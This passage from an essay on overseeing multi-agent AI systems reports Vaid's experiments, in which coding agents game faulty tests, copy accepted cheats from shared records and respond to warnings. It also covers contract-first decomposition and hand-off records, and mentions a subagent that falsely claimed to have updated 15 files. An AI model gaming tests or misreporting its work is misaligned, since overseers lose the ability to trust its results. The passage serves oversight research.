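In the first round, when the record was still empty and held no example to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members given an empty record without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The agents seem to have treated a description of the checking procedure as permission to cheat.

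Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 still cheated. From the record, they could learn that the cheat was unacceptable, but also how to pass a test that no code could pass without cheating. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would help.

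Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% cheated if it was labelled as accepted. In another experiment without labels, one cheater's code led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends on the problem as well as on the network.

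The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment from 2026 in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Also, no honest program could pass any of the problems in Vaid's study, which gave the models a stronger incentive to cheat than most work does.

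Copying makes agreement between agents weaker evidence for an overseer. If 20 agents submit similar programs that all pass, 19 of the agents may have read the first program.

Sharing less information between agents seems to limit the spread of cheating. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. A hand-off that loses information can therefore keep a bad example from spreading, but it may also lose a warning.

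One compromise would be for each agent to do its own part before it sees the others' work, but to share warnings at once. Vaid recommends that the system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. The human overseer should also see any warning, because an agent that reports a faulty test has found an error in the overseer's checks.

### Dividing until every part has a check

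Many of these problems would be smaller if nobody had to trust a subagent's report without checking it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If a result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent keeps dividing the task until each part suits an available check, such as a set of software tests or a formal proof. The paper calls this *contract-first decomposition* because the agents agree on the check before the work starts.

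This reverses the usual order, in which an orchestrator divides work for speed and someone later works out how to check it. For the company's accounts, "review department A's spending" would be too vague to delegate, but "match each of these entries to an invoice and list those that do not match" would be acceptable because another agent or a person could repeat the matching.

The proposal also covers longer chains, in which agent A delegates to B and B passes part of the work to C. A may have no access to C, so B checks C's work and signs a report, which might say that C completed the subtask with a quality score of 0.87. A then checks B's own work and the signed report. The signature shows who is responsible, but not whether the score is right.

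Tomašev and colleagues present a framework without experiments, so we don't know how much it would improve oversight. They acknowledge that people may disagree about subjective work even with detailed criteria, and that some errors appear long after everyone has accepted the result. Checks take time and money, and agents that compete on price have a reason to skip them. If a system asks people to approve too many small parts, they may start approving without looking. Very small tasks may not be worth delegating, because agreeing on a check can take more time or money than the work itself.

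A part can also be easy to check without being what the user asked for, as with the Lord Huron song. Finding the song's release year is an ideal part by this standard, since anyone can check that the answer is 2015, but the user asked about the book and still gets the wrong year. Vaid's programming problems also had automatic checks, but one faulty test rejected honest work and accepted cheats. Before relying on check results, an overseer has to know that the parts match the request and that the checks accept correct work.

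Some tasks also never divide entirely into parts with precise checks, because they require a value judgment, such as choosing between two transport systems. If a person delegates only the checkable parts, they have to make that judgment themselves.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can also arise from interactions between components that each work as designed. Tomašev and colleagues add that harm spread over harmless-looking parts may be visible only to someone who sees the parts together. So at least one reviewer needs the original request, the list of parts and the combined result in the same context.

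### A record that lets a person trace one error

An overseer can't read everything every subagent did, but a short record of each hand-off may be enough to trace an error. The software that runs the agents should fill in as much of the record as possible, including the exact instruction, the files the subagent opened and any error messages. A subagent that writes its own record might report a step it never took, like the agent that claimed to have updated 15 files.

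The full record can stay in a file while the orchestrator receives only the result and a list of problems, which keeps the orchestrator's context short and preserves the evidence. A program can also check some of the record. *Maat* (2026) describes checks for missing fields and for names or other items that change between hand-offs. These checks can detect an empty field, but not false information in a completed one.

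In the example of the duplicate entry in the company's accounts, suppose an orchestrator gave each department's ledger to a subagent. The user sees a total of 500,000, but the bank statements show payments of only 460,000. With only the two departments' totals, the user would have to go through 500 ledger entries to find the cause of the difference. The following records would make that search unnecessary.

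| Field | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "How much did the company spend this year?" | The same |
| Instruction received | "Add up every entry in ledger A." | "Add up every entry in ledger B." |
| Assumption added by the orchestrator | No invoice is in both ledgers | The same |
| Source | Ledger A, 5 January version, 300 entries | Ledger B, 5 January version, 200 entries |
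| Result | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Evidence | List of entries with invoice numbers and amounts | The same |
| Problems | Scan of invoice 2207 would not open | None |
| Not checked | Whether each invoice belongs to department A | Whether each invoice belongs to department B |

The user first confirms that the two results add up to 500,000, so the orchestrator added them correctly. The user then sorts the two lists together by invoice number. Invoice 2207, for 40,000, is entry 118 in ledger A and entry 64 in ledger B, which accounts for the whole difference.

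The user needs the invoice itself to find out which entry is wrong. According to the record for department A, the scan would not open, but the copy attached to ledger B opens and is addressed to department B. So entry 118 should not be in ledger A.

The user can also see that the orchestrator assumed no invoice was in both ledgers, and that nobody asked a subagent to test this assumption.
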